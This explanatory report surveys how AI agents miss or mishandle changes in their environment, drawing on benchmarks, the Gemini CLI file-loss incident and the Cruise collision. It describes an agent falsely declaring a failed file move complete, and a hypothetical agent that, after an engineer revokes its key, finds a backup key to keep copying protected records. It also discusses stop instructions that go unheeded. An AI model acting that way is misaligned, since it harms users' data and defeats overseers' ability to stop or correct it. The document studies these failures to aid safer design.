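An agent can score low on Adaptability even when it was notified of the event. At the medium level, notice of a friend's reply is in the context window before the next call to the model, so many of the failures in Gaia2 probably happened after the notice arrived. The agent might have overlooked the reply, misunderstood it, or made a mistake in some other part of the task. *One Step, Four Clocks* makes a similar objection to overall success rates, which don't distinguish an agent that missed a change from one that acted on an outdated decision or acted too late. Its test environment, ChronotopeGym, separately records when the environment changed, when the agent could observe the change, when the agent committed to a decision, and when its action arrived.

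Agents seem to perform worse when their environment includes irrelevant events. GPT-5 (high) averaged 48.2% across Gaia2's first five categories but solved only 35.4% of the Noise tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking averaged 40.1% and solved 31.2%. The comparison is rough because the Noise tasks are altered versions of a smaller set of scenarios. They also combine irrelevant events with faulty tools, so distraction may account for only part of the drop.

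Long inputs can cause problems even without interruptions. Feng and colleagues give each helper its own shorter context partly to avoid "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. They cite a 2025 paper by Yufeng Du and colleagues, *Context length alone hurts LLM performance despite perfect retrieval*. If that title is right, a model can find the relevant fact in a long input and still use it less well than it would in a short one. An agent that can repeat a notice when asked may therefore still not have taken it into account in its work as it should have.

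In a system of several agents, one agent can also receive new information without the others changing what they do. Feng and colleagues tested AutoAgents, which fixes each agent's role before work begins. It solved none of Gaia2's Adaptability tasks with any of three models, while the same models working alone solved between 21.9% and 37.5%. The researchers attribute such results largely to instructions that stay the same after circumstances change. That is plausible, but AutoAgents also did worse than the single agents on most of the other Gaia2 tasks, so it has other weaknesses.

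Some events are easy for an agent to miss because nothing flags them. According to *DynaWeave* (2026), the ToolMaze benchmark makes tools fail both explicitly and implicitly. An explicit failure typically comes with an error message, while an implicit one has to be inferred from the tool's result.

### The folder that Gemini CLI did not create

A similar failure destroyed a user's files in July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new sub-folder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent pointed out that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.

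In *Remediation*, Vanlightly uses the session transcript to reconstruct what followed. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time to a folder that did not exist. It then listed the old folder's contents, found no files and declared this stage of the job complete.

Vanlightly writes that each move deleted a file, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the moves overwrote all but one. The second version is more specific and makes technical sense, because if a destination folder does not exist, a move command may treat its name as a new name for the file. Each file would then replace the one before it, leaving only the last.

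The agent checked its work by looking in the old folder, but that folder would be empty whether the files had moved safely or the agent had destroyed them. Finding it empty should therefore not have changed the agent's belief about whether the move had worked. Listing the new folder would have shown whether the files were there, and listing it after the first move would have saved nearly all of them.

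It is less clear whether the agent received any sign that the command had failed. The terminal may have returned an error message that the agent overlooked or misread, or it may have returned nothing informative. Vanlightly's account is compatible with both. The agent's own explanation does not help much. According to Slashdot, the agent searched for the files several times and then said that a review of its commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". By then it knew that the files were missing, and it was interpreting the same record that it had misinterpreted before.

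Gupta's account, which Vanlightly quotes, agrees with this sequence. He describes the agent as remembering files in "a location that the operating system insisted had never existed". All the accounts come from Gupta and his record of the session, so they are not independent. But the record includes the commands, which makes it better evidence than memory alone. When Gupta asked the agent to undo the moves, it couldn't, partly because it was looking for the files in a folder that had never existed.

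### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Agents that control vehicles have many more sensors, but information about an event can still be lost between the sensors and the decision. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. She suffered serious injuries. Cruise recalled and changed the software a month later, but the case is still useful because few failures of perception have such a detailed public record. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the technical investigation it commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

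The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The table combines Exponent's findings with the timeline in Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | What happened | What the car's software did |
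|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The pedestrian was crossing the Nissan's lane | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but did not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | Did not predict that she would enter the car's lane, though a camera recorded the collision |
| −0.78 | She landed in the car's lane | Tracked her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | The car was travelling at 19.1 mph | Began to steer and brake because it detected "occupied space" ahead |
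| 0 | The car's front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | Registered a collision on the car's side |
| 1.78 | The car stopped | Looked for a place to pull over |
| 1.83 | The car moved off, dragging her | Began a manoeuvre to reach the edge of the road |
| 3.8 | Her body resisted the car's movement | Registered a loss of traction |
| 5.8 | One wheel had turned much more than the others | Diagnosed a fault and began to stop |
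| 8.8 | The car came to rest, about 20 feet further on | |

Exponent found no faulty sensor, computer or other hardware that could have contributed. It concluded that the root cause of the second movement was the collision detection system's mistake about which side of the car had hit the pedestrian. The system worked out where an impact had occurred from the tracks of nearby objects just before it. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Only a raised leg was visible, bent out towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car. The software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, and therefore pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop.

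A mistake in the car's map contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, an acceptable place to stay, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

The car moved the second time because its software had the wrong location for her, not because it failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. When choosing how to respond to a collision, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person. A recall notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the same weakness in general terms, saying that a Cruise car might pull over when it should have stayed put after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

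The car's left side camera also captured evidence that something was badly wrong. Her feet and lower legs were in its view from the collision until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, so the part of the software that chose the manoeuvre received nothing it could use.

The difference in wheel speeds was also evidence. According to Luu's notes on the full investigation, it arose because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, but the software attributed it to a failed speed sensor. This misdiagnosis helped by stopping a manoeuvre that could have continued for 100 feet. The software may have had no state for "there is a person under the car", like the unaware agents in the previous section, but this is speculative because the published investigation leaves out much of how the software worked.

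Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argues that the car should have made more use of the data it already had. It had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, recorded another vehicle hitting her a few feet away, and then lost track of her. Koopman thinks the car should therefore have stayed stationary until a remote operator had assessed the situation, but it waited about a twentieth of a second. Exponent also concedes that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

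Exponent and Koopman differ more over the first impact. Exponent concludes that the car might not have been able to avoid it even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it either. Koopman, citing a calculation in Exponent's own report, says that braking the moment the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented contact. The two claims are hard to reconcile from the published text, much of which Cruise redacted. On either view, the car lost time because its software did not anticipate that a person in the next lane might end up in the car's lane.

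People at Cruise were also slow to learn of the dragging. Remote operators connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again, and one later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the car's hood and hearing the bumps. The car sent Cruise a three-second video of the collision, and a few minutes later a 14-second video that did not include the dragging. By Luu's account, an engineer sent the first known internal message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the collision, having worked out from the remote operators' data that the car had moved.

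## Changes between looking and acting

An agent that reads its environment correctly can still go wrong if something changes before it acts. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a call with a colleague, Priya, on Thursday. At 2:00 pm the agent reads Priya's calendar and finds that she is free at 3:00 pm that Thursday. The model takes ten seconds to choose the slot and write an invitation, and the harness then asks the user to approve it. At 2:01 pm somebody else books Priya for the same slot. The user approves at 2:03 pm, and the agent sends the request to add the call. If the calendar accepts overlapping events, the request succeeds, the agent reports that it has booked the call, and Priya has two meetings at once.

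The agent's information was true at 14:00 and out of date a minute later. Computer scientists call the interval between 14:00 and 14:03 the gap between time of check and time of use. Such gaps have caused faults in ordinary software for decades, but they tend to be longer in agents built on language models. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single reasoning step by an agent in a web browser at 5 to 15 seconds. The page can keep changing during that time because the agent cannot pause it.

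Queued actions make the gap longer. If the model requests several actions at once, the last one relies on an observation made before the first. Long runs also add to the gap, because a calendar entry the agent read three hours ago looks the same in the context window as one it read just now. Human approval takes time too. In the example, the user's three-minute delay made up most of the time in which the other person could take the slot.

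### How often agents rely on an unchanged state

Many everyday tasks contain such a gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a published test set in which agents handle email, calendars, bank payments, travel bookings and Slack messages. They removed tasks about malicious instructions and tasks that needed only one tool call, which left 66. They examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand and found that in 56 of them, a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read had not changed. They did not change anything while the agents were working, so their study doesn't show how often this assumption fails.

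Researchers tried three remedies with GPT-4o as the agent's model. Rewriting the user's request to encourage safer plans reduced the number of plans with a gap between looking and acting from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found only 25% of the gaps in the correct sequences of calls and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The third remedy combined two tools into one, so that the second ran right after the first without waiting for the model. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. But the model can't consider the first result before the second tool runs, so somebody has to give the combined tool a rule for when to go ahead.

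With all three remedies in place, the share of completed runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans had a gap. The figure probably includes only the gaps that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, and eight is 12% of 66. In that case, the number of tasks with a detected gap fell from eight to five, and most of the gaps went uncounted.

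Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on web pages that changed between the agent's observation and its action. They built nine of these pages, which changed on a fixed schedule, and added five real websites with similar behaviour.

| What changed | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | A subscription box appears over the link the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
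| The data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| The time allowed | A one-time passcode expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three handled layout changes because they choose a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. This method doesn't help when the button stays the same but the price next to it rises. These results show what happens when a page changes after an agent looks at it and before the agent acts, but not how often that happens in normal use.

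Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents, a sample program from OpenAI. The check records changes to the page while the model is deciding what to do. If anything relevant has changed just before the agent acts, the check cancels the action and alerts the user. Over ten runs of each case, the agent had failed in all 14 cases without the check and failed in none with it. Warning the model in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because the model still acts on what it saw several seconds earlier.

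The check adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the final look and the action. Its main drawback is probably unnecessary interruptions, because an advertisement that refreshes can set it off. The agent also had zero failures partly because merely stopping did not count as one. If a user's passcode has expired, for example, the agent avoids submitting an invalid code, but the user is still not logged in.

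### Results that arrive while the agent is working

An agent can create a similar problem for itself by delegating. Suppose a main agent asks one helper to test some code and another to tidy it up. The first helper reports that all tests pass, and then the second changes the code. The report now describes an earlier version of the code, but nothing in it indicates this, so the main agent has to work out that it should run the tests again.

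Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Async-RBench*, based one of their tests on this situation. The benchmark has 200 tasks, with 25 in each of eight scenarios:

- An authoritative result arrives after the agent has already done work that depends on it.
- An out-of-date result arrives after a newer one.
- Two results conflict.
- The same result arrives twice.
- A partial result arrives before the complete one.
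- A helper fails.
- A result affects more of the task than the agent had planned for.
- An important result is delayed while resources run short.

For each task, the researchers wrote down what the agent should change when the result arrives, what it should keep, what it must not do and what it should check again. Half of the response score depends on the share of applicable response requirements the agent meets, and the other half on whether the final state is correct. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added some late requirements to a research proposal and preserved the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It met two of the three applicable response requirements and reached the correct final state, so it scored (2/3 + 1)/2, or 83.3 out of 100.

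The average scores were much lower, ranging from 19.2 to 45.1. The table also gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when results arrived during the work and when they arrived together after all the helpers had finished.

| Agent | Response score | Success, results together | Success, results during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.1 | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 41.3% | 38.8% |
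| Qwen3.7 Plus | 38.2 | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 33.4 | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 40.2% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6 | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 29.8 | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.1 | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 19.2 | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| Average | 32.6 | 29.7% | 26.0% |

The requirements seem possible to meet despite the agents' low response scores, because programs written to give the right response scored between 96.4 and 98.8. The agents also made some use of the results. When Zeng and colleagues had three of the models continue without seeing the new result, the range of scores fell from 19.2–39.7 to 3.7–16.1.

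Agents scored lowest when a result arrived twice (8.6 on average) or a helper failed (12.2). They averaged 40.2 when an out-of-date result arrived after a newer one, such as an old offer arriving after the agent had saved a new agreement. An agent that finished before the result arrived scored zero, so some of these scores understate how well agents handle results they receive. Finishing early is still a failure to wait for relevant information, but it is a different failure from misjudging a result.

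All nine agents completed fewer tasks when results arrived during the work, and their completion rates fell by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. The helpers ran separately under each arrangement and may have produced different work, so the smallest falls could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why every agent did worse. In one failure, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a helper still held half of the plans the agent needed, and the shutdown cancelled the helper.

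Instructing agents to rebuild the rest of their plan after every result did not help much. When Zeng and colleagues gave Terra, Luna and Gemini this instruction, response scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points, while the number of model calls rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. The researchers do not report whether the agents followed the instruction, so it is unclear whether they failed to rebuild their plans or rebuilt them badly.

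### Tools that change

The tools an agent uses can change too. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the published histories of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

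A test of the effect on agents used 123 servers and 201 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 revised the servers' code to imitate real updates, and twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers and again after three and five rounds of revision. Another model graded how well they completed each task on a scale from 1 to 10. Between the original and last versions, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4%). Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77, and the scores of a few weaker models did not fall at all.

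Small changes to a tool's description could change how the agent searched. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the ticket tool's original description, it searched by city name and found them all. The revised description mentioned that another tool could supply station codes. City names would still have worked, but the agent looked up codes and searched only one station in each city.

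The tools in this benchmark change only between runs, and the agent receives the current descriptions at the start of each run. The decline therefore shows that agents can do worse with altered tools even when their information is up to date. Some of the decline may also come from the tasks, which Liu and colleagues wrote for the original tools. When they tested real older versions of 50 servers, the three strongest models did 4.1% to 12.3% worse than with the current versions. If updates made tools harder to use, the models should have done worse with the current versions. A mismatch between the tasks and the tools would explain both results.

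An agent's memory of how a tool works can also become outdated. Memory still helped in this benchmark, where adding a memory component to GPT-5.4 raised its score with the last version from 6.24 to 6.71.

### Noticing how much time has passed

An agent has more reason to reread a calendar after three hours than after three seconds, but it needs a way to tell how much time has passed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a language model observes text, not elapsed time. A minute's wait and a week's wait therefore leave the same text in its context window. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) suggests that a model could in theory, given its speed, estimate how long its own writing takes from the amount of text it has produced, but this would not help it measure a wait.

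The harness can supply the missing information by putting a timestamp on each message. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use these timestamps. The researchers wrote 1,864 conversations about things that change at different speeds, from share prices to published regulations. Each ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long wait before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges were confident.

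They compared 18 models with these judgements, using a measure on which random guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the models had no way to know how long the wait had been, and the best scored just over 55%. With timestamps, no model scored more than 65%. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, including when people thought it unnecessary. Most also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they partly judged the age of information by the number of messages since. In the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models, fewer than 4% of the passages cited a timestamp.

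A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but hardly helped most other models. Training on such cases greatly improved the small open models that Cheng and colleagues tried.

These models are mostly from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But *AgentTime* (October 2026), which studies whether agents can predict and control how long they work, also notes that agents keep failing even when they have timestamps. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated against the clock. Giving them time updates during the negotiation, instead of only the total time at the start, changed the outcomes, which suggests that they were not keeping track of time themselves. A developer who wants an agent to reread old information should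 probably have the harness enforce this instead of relying on the model to notice that the information is old.

### Checking at the moment of writing

Database designers have long had to deal with several users changing the same record. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested the designers' methods on actions an agent might propose, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or giving somebody access to a system. They ran 16 such operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and had another program make a change just before the agent's action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. The table applies each method to Priya's calendar and gives the results from the database.

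| Method | In the calendar example | Unsafe writes, as a share of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Add the call | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Reread, then write | Read the calendar again and add the call if 3 pm is free | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Version number | Add the call only if the calendar has the same version number as when the agent read it | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
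| Condition in the write | Tell the calendar to add the call only if 3 pm is free | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock | Prevent other changes, check 3 pm, add the call and release the calendar | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Serializable transaction | Check and add the call, and have the database start again if another change conflicts | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

Rereading appears useless here because the test placed every change in the brief gap between the second reading and the write. It worked far better when changes came at random times. In one busy setting, writing without a check was unsafe in 66.0% of attempts, while writing after rereading was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts in any setting. Rereading is therefore a sensible minimum for tools that offer nothing better, but it only shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed.

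The last four methods close the gap by making the check and the write atomic, so no other change can come between them. They take less than a millisecond, which hardly matters next to several seconds of reasoning, but they have more significant drawbacks.

A version number changes with every edit, so a version check blocks the booking even if a colleague has only added a note to Priya's Monday meeting. When 70% of the changes in a busy database were harmless, version checks needlessly blocked 45.5% of attempts. Only 33.5% of attempts completed safely, compared with 77.8% when the write included a condition instead.

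Safety also depends on whether the model or the software records the version number. When Phi-4-mini, a small model, had to copy the number it had seen into its request, it wrote a different number 43.7% of the time. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed and the action went ahead on stale information. This made 14.7% of the model's decisions unsafe. When the software recorded the number, there were no unsafe writes in the same test.

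A lock makes everyone else wait, which is tolerable for half a millisecond, but few companies would accept a calendar that freezes for ten seconds whenever an agent is thinking. In the test with random timing, the agents thought first and took the lock only for the last check and the write. A serializable transaction doesn't make others wait in the same way, but it has to repeat work when changes conflict.

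A condition check catches only the problems that somebody thought to write a condition for. The condition "3 pm is free" will not stop the agent from booking a call on a day when Priya is on leave, if only the personnel system records her leave. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. Comparing version numbers caught the three that changed the record in question but missed the two that changed something elsewhere in the database. In one of those two, a new job had started to rely on a file the agent was about to delete.

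Adding a condition about other jobs only partly solved this. It worked if the job had registered its use of the file before the deletion began, but failed in all 100 trials in which the registration and the deletion overlapped. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock first. This requires changing every program that might register a use of the file, as well as the agent's own tools. That is harder when the relevant fact is stored in another company's system, and a web page usually offers no such lock.

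A blocked agent also has to respond sensibly. Zheng and colleagues told four small models that the database had blocked their action, in cases where retrying could not be safe. When the message said only that the version had changed, and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried 48.2% of the time. With the current record attached, this fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message said that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition and gave the current value. The guard would still have stopped the retries, but an agent without a guard might have done damage.

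Larger benchmarks show similar behaviour. *STT-Arena* (2026), which changes the situation while an agent is using its tools, lists acting on outdated information as one of the main kinds of failure. Models often repeat nearly the same call instead of checking what has changed. In one case, an agent kept retrying a route that had become blocked.

Repeating a tool call is also risky when the agent does not know whether the first attempt worked. If the calendar stops responding just after the agent books a call with Priya, the booking may or may not have gone through, and a second attempt could enter it twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a layer of software around each tool that checks for the intended result before trying again. This check has to be reliable. If the calendar takes a minute to show new events, an agent that checks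 after ten seconds will find the slot empty and book the call again.

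## Noticing what people do

A condition such as "3 pm is free" protects an agent's work from changes unrelated to the agent. But sometimes a person changes something because of what the agent is doing. Suppose an agent is copying customer records from an old database to a new one. An engineer, Marta, notices that the copy includes medical notes that have to stay in the old system, so she revokes the key that lets the agent read the old database. The agent's next request fails with the message "access denied". The agent searches the configuration files, finds a backup program's key, and uses it to copy the remaining records.

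### Three things to know about a human action

The agent may have lacked any of three pieces of information about what Marta did.

| What the agent may not know | In the example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| That the action happened | A person revoked the key | An error message that gives the cause |
| What it was meant to achieve | Marta wanted to keep the medical notes in the old system | A note from Marta, or her answer to a question |
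| Whether it changes what the agent is permitted to do | The agent may no longer copy these records with any key | A decision by someone with authority over the job |

The message "access denied" does little to show that a person acted. Suppose that in any hour there is a 4% chance that the key expires or the database develops a fault, and a 1% chance that somebody revokes the key. If all of these produce the same message, the agent should put the chance that somebody revoked the key at one in five. An agent that assumes a technical fault ignores this possibility, so looking for another key seems like a sensible repair.

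Even with a better message, such as "key revoked by an administrator", the agent would still not know why the key was revoked. Companies also revoke keys as part of regular replacement or after someone leaks one.

An agent may know the purpose and still not know what it is permitted to do. If Marta had revoked the key because it had leaked, the copying might still be authorised, but the agent would need a new key from somebody entitled to issue one. The backup program's key works, but that doesn't mean the agent is allowed to use it. An agent can also know that it must stop without knowing why, as when a message reads "an administrator has suspended this job". Of the three, permission matters most for safety, and an agent that is unsure about it can stop and ask.

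### Sharing a workspace

Agents can also misread people who are trying to help them. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works in the design program Figma, on the same canvas as its user. After each step, the agent checked how the canvas had changed, but it could not tell the user's changes from its own. When ten professional designers tried it, it sometimes reverted or misinterpreted their edits. Designers who experienced this avoided stepping in while the agent was working, so it missed corrections they might have made.

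The researchers then built a second version, called Cleo, with three new components. One detects what the user changed while the agent was inactive, another separates the user's actions from the agent's during a run, and the third revises the agent's plan if the user's actions conflict with it or suggest a new direction. Twelve designers used Cleo for 255 turns, each consisting of a request and the agent's work on it. In about a third of the turns, the designers worked directly on the canvas or with the agent's unfinished output while the agent was running.

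The same kind of edit can have different purposes, and the agent should respond differently to each. A designer who restyles a button may be showing the agent how to style the others, in which case the agent should imitate the edit. The designer may instead be completing one of the agent's remaining tasks, which the agent should then drop, or developing a separate copy, which the agent should leave alone. Cleo's components address whether a person acted and why, but not whether the action changes the agent's permissions. The two trials had different participants and procedures, so comparing them doesn't show how much the new components helped.

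*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty of sharing control more directly. In the test, an agent at a phone company helps a customer whose phone isn't working. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the phone, for example by turning off airplane mode. The agent depends on the customer to carry out instructions and report what happened. Another language model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer.

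GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 phone tasks as the agent, and o4-mini solved 42%. When the researchers removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools, GPT-4.1 solved 18 percentage points more of the tasks and o4-mini solved 25 points more. Some of this difference may have other causes, because the agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success. It also avoided mistakes by the simulated customer, which annotators found had prevented a solution in three of 50 conversations.

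Newer models rarely fail these tasks. In 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, and Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* listed three other models at about 99%. A model that solves 99.3% of the tasks with a customer could score at most 0.7 points higher without one, so these models can't show the large gap seen in 2025.

But success with this customer is weak evidence that an agent would notice what Marta did. Barres and colleagues designed the customer to use the phone mainly when the agent asks, so the agent usually knows which action to expect and can ask about the result. Marta acted without being asked and didn't tell the agent. Her case is closer to the unrequested edits in *SWE-Touch*, which lowered coding agents' success even when a message announced them.

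### Corrections during a task

Users often change a request after the agent has started work. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this in 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a discussion forum and a map. They rewrote each request to be incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, and wrote a later message that added, corrected or withdrew a detail. They first ran the agent on the rewritten request alone, then ran it again and sent the message after 60% as many steps.

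The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when the later message added a requirement. In the runs without the message, the researchers still judged the result against the full request.

| Model | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
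| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

All six models made some use of the message. Most successes came within about ten actions of its arrival. The effect was even clearer when the message corrected a mistake. Opus completed 2% of those tasks without the correction and 54% with it.

The remaining failures are harder to interpret. Opus failed 45% of the tasks with an added requirement, but it might have failed many of them even if it had received the full request at the start. We can't tell from the runs without the message, because those agents never learned what the user wanted.

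Zou and colleagues also sent up to three messages in the same run. Success generally rose with each message, as expected when each supplies information the agent needs. DeepSeek's success fell from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three. The researchers take this drop as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but it amounts to only one task out of 165.

One of their examples shows how an agent can receive a correction without applying it. The user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the journey starts at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changes the field, recalculates the routes and then answers. The failing agent may even acknowledge the new starting point, so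 an acknowledgement doesn't prove that it has changed its work.

### Corrections that arrive while the model is thinking

These messages arrived between actions. A model that reasons at length before it acts may spend minutes on a single step. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model normally has to finish thinking before it can respond to anything new. If Marta writes to the agent during that time, her message usually has to wait.

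Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied what happens when a message is inserted partway through a model's reasoning. They altered mathematics and programming problems, such as by changing a number or leaving out a constraint, and recorded a model's full reasoning on the altered version. They then cut this reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted a correction and had the model continue. An answer counted as right only if it took the correction into account. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, which are published for anyone to run. Commercial services generally don't let researchers insert text into a model's reasoning.

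Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Often the model read the correction but did not trust it. In one programming problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to *y*, and the correction changes the lowest score to 1. The model quotes the correction, notices that it contradicts the original problem and goes back and forth between the two. The researchers call this "self-doubt". When the correction came 30% of the way through, they attributed about 80% of the errors to it. GPT-5 classified the errors, and the researchers checked its labels. GPT-OSS showed little self-doubt, so reasoning models don't necessarily have this problem.

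The model showed self-doubt even though its instructions warned it to expect updates from the user. Some doubt is reasonable, because the correction appears in the middle of the model's own reasoning and contradicts the question. An agent that believed every such insertion would be easy to deceive. When the researchers added a sentence in the model's voice saying that it had verified the update came from the user, the self-doubt disappeared on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and decreased on harder ones. A developer using this method would need to make sure the sentence was true.

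Other researchers have tried to remove the wait altogether. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs several streams of text from the same model at once. Each stream can read what the others have written so far, so one can take in a message or write to the user while another continues to reason. The researchers tested this on 500 mathematics problems in which a missing detail arrived during the reasoning, and on 513 visual questions in which they later replaced a misleading image with the correct one.

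The agents could use both kinds of update, but their accuracy fell when the update came later. It fell somewhat faster with images because these questions needed less reasoning, so the agents had sometimes answered before the new image arrived. The agents also received a notice that the image had changed, so the test doesn't show whether they would have noticed the change by themselves.

### When a stop instruction has no effect

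If Marta tells the agent to stop, her message has no effect until it reaches the model, and delivery can fail in several ways.

A message may arrive on a channel the agent isn't reading. If Marta writes "stop" in the engineering team's group chat and the agent reads only its own terminal session, the agent won't see her message.

The model may also not receive the message until a running action finishes, as happens with an ordinary message to Claude Code. Suppose an agent runs a single command that deletes 200 emails at a rate of two per second. The user sends "stop" after ten seconds, when the command has deleted 20 emails. If the harness delivers messages only between actions, the model reads this one 90 seconds later, after the other 180 emails have been deleted. An agent that used a separate command for each email could have read the message much sooner.

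An agent can also lose an instruction it has already received when the harness replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary (context compaction). A summary focused on the agent's progress may leave out a standing rule such as "ask before you delete anything", especially if the agent has not yet needed it. Later summaries are based on earlier ones, so the rule is unlikely to return unless the user repeats it or the harness keeps a separate copy.

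Even a command that takes effect in the software may not end the behaviour the user wanted to stop. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues cut models' reasoning short by inserting the marker that closes it, so that the models had to answer. On hard problems, the models often continued reasoning in the answer itself, which could then be ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they sometimes reasoned in code comments. A marker or message only influences what the model writes next. Ending the agent's process on the computer stops the agent regardless of what the model writes, although commands it has already sent to other systems may still take effect.

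### Telling lost instructions from disregarded ones

An agent may carry on after someone has told it to stop because it never received the instruction, or because it received the instruction and disregarded it. Fixing the first problem mostly means changing the harness and the channels the agent reads, but better delivery won't fix the second. The agent's behaviour may look the same in both cases, but supervisors can tell them apart with the right records.

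| Records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The harness has no entry for the instruction | The instruction went to a channel the agent doesn't read, or failed in transit |
| The harness received the instruction, but the action began before the next call to the model | The instruction was waiting |
| An earlier call to the model included the instruction, but the call that produced the action did not | Compaction or some other shortening of the context removed it |
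| The call that produced the action included the instruction | The agent received the instruction and did not follow it |

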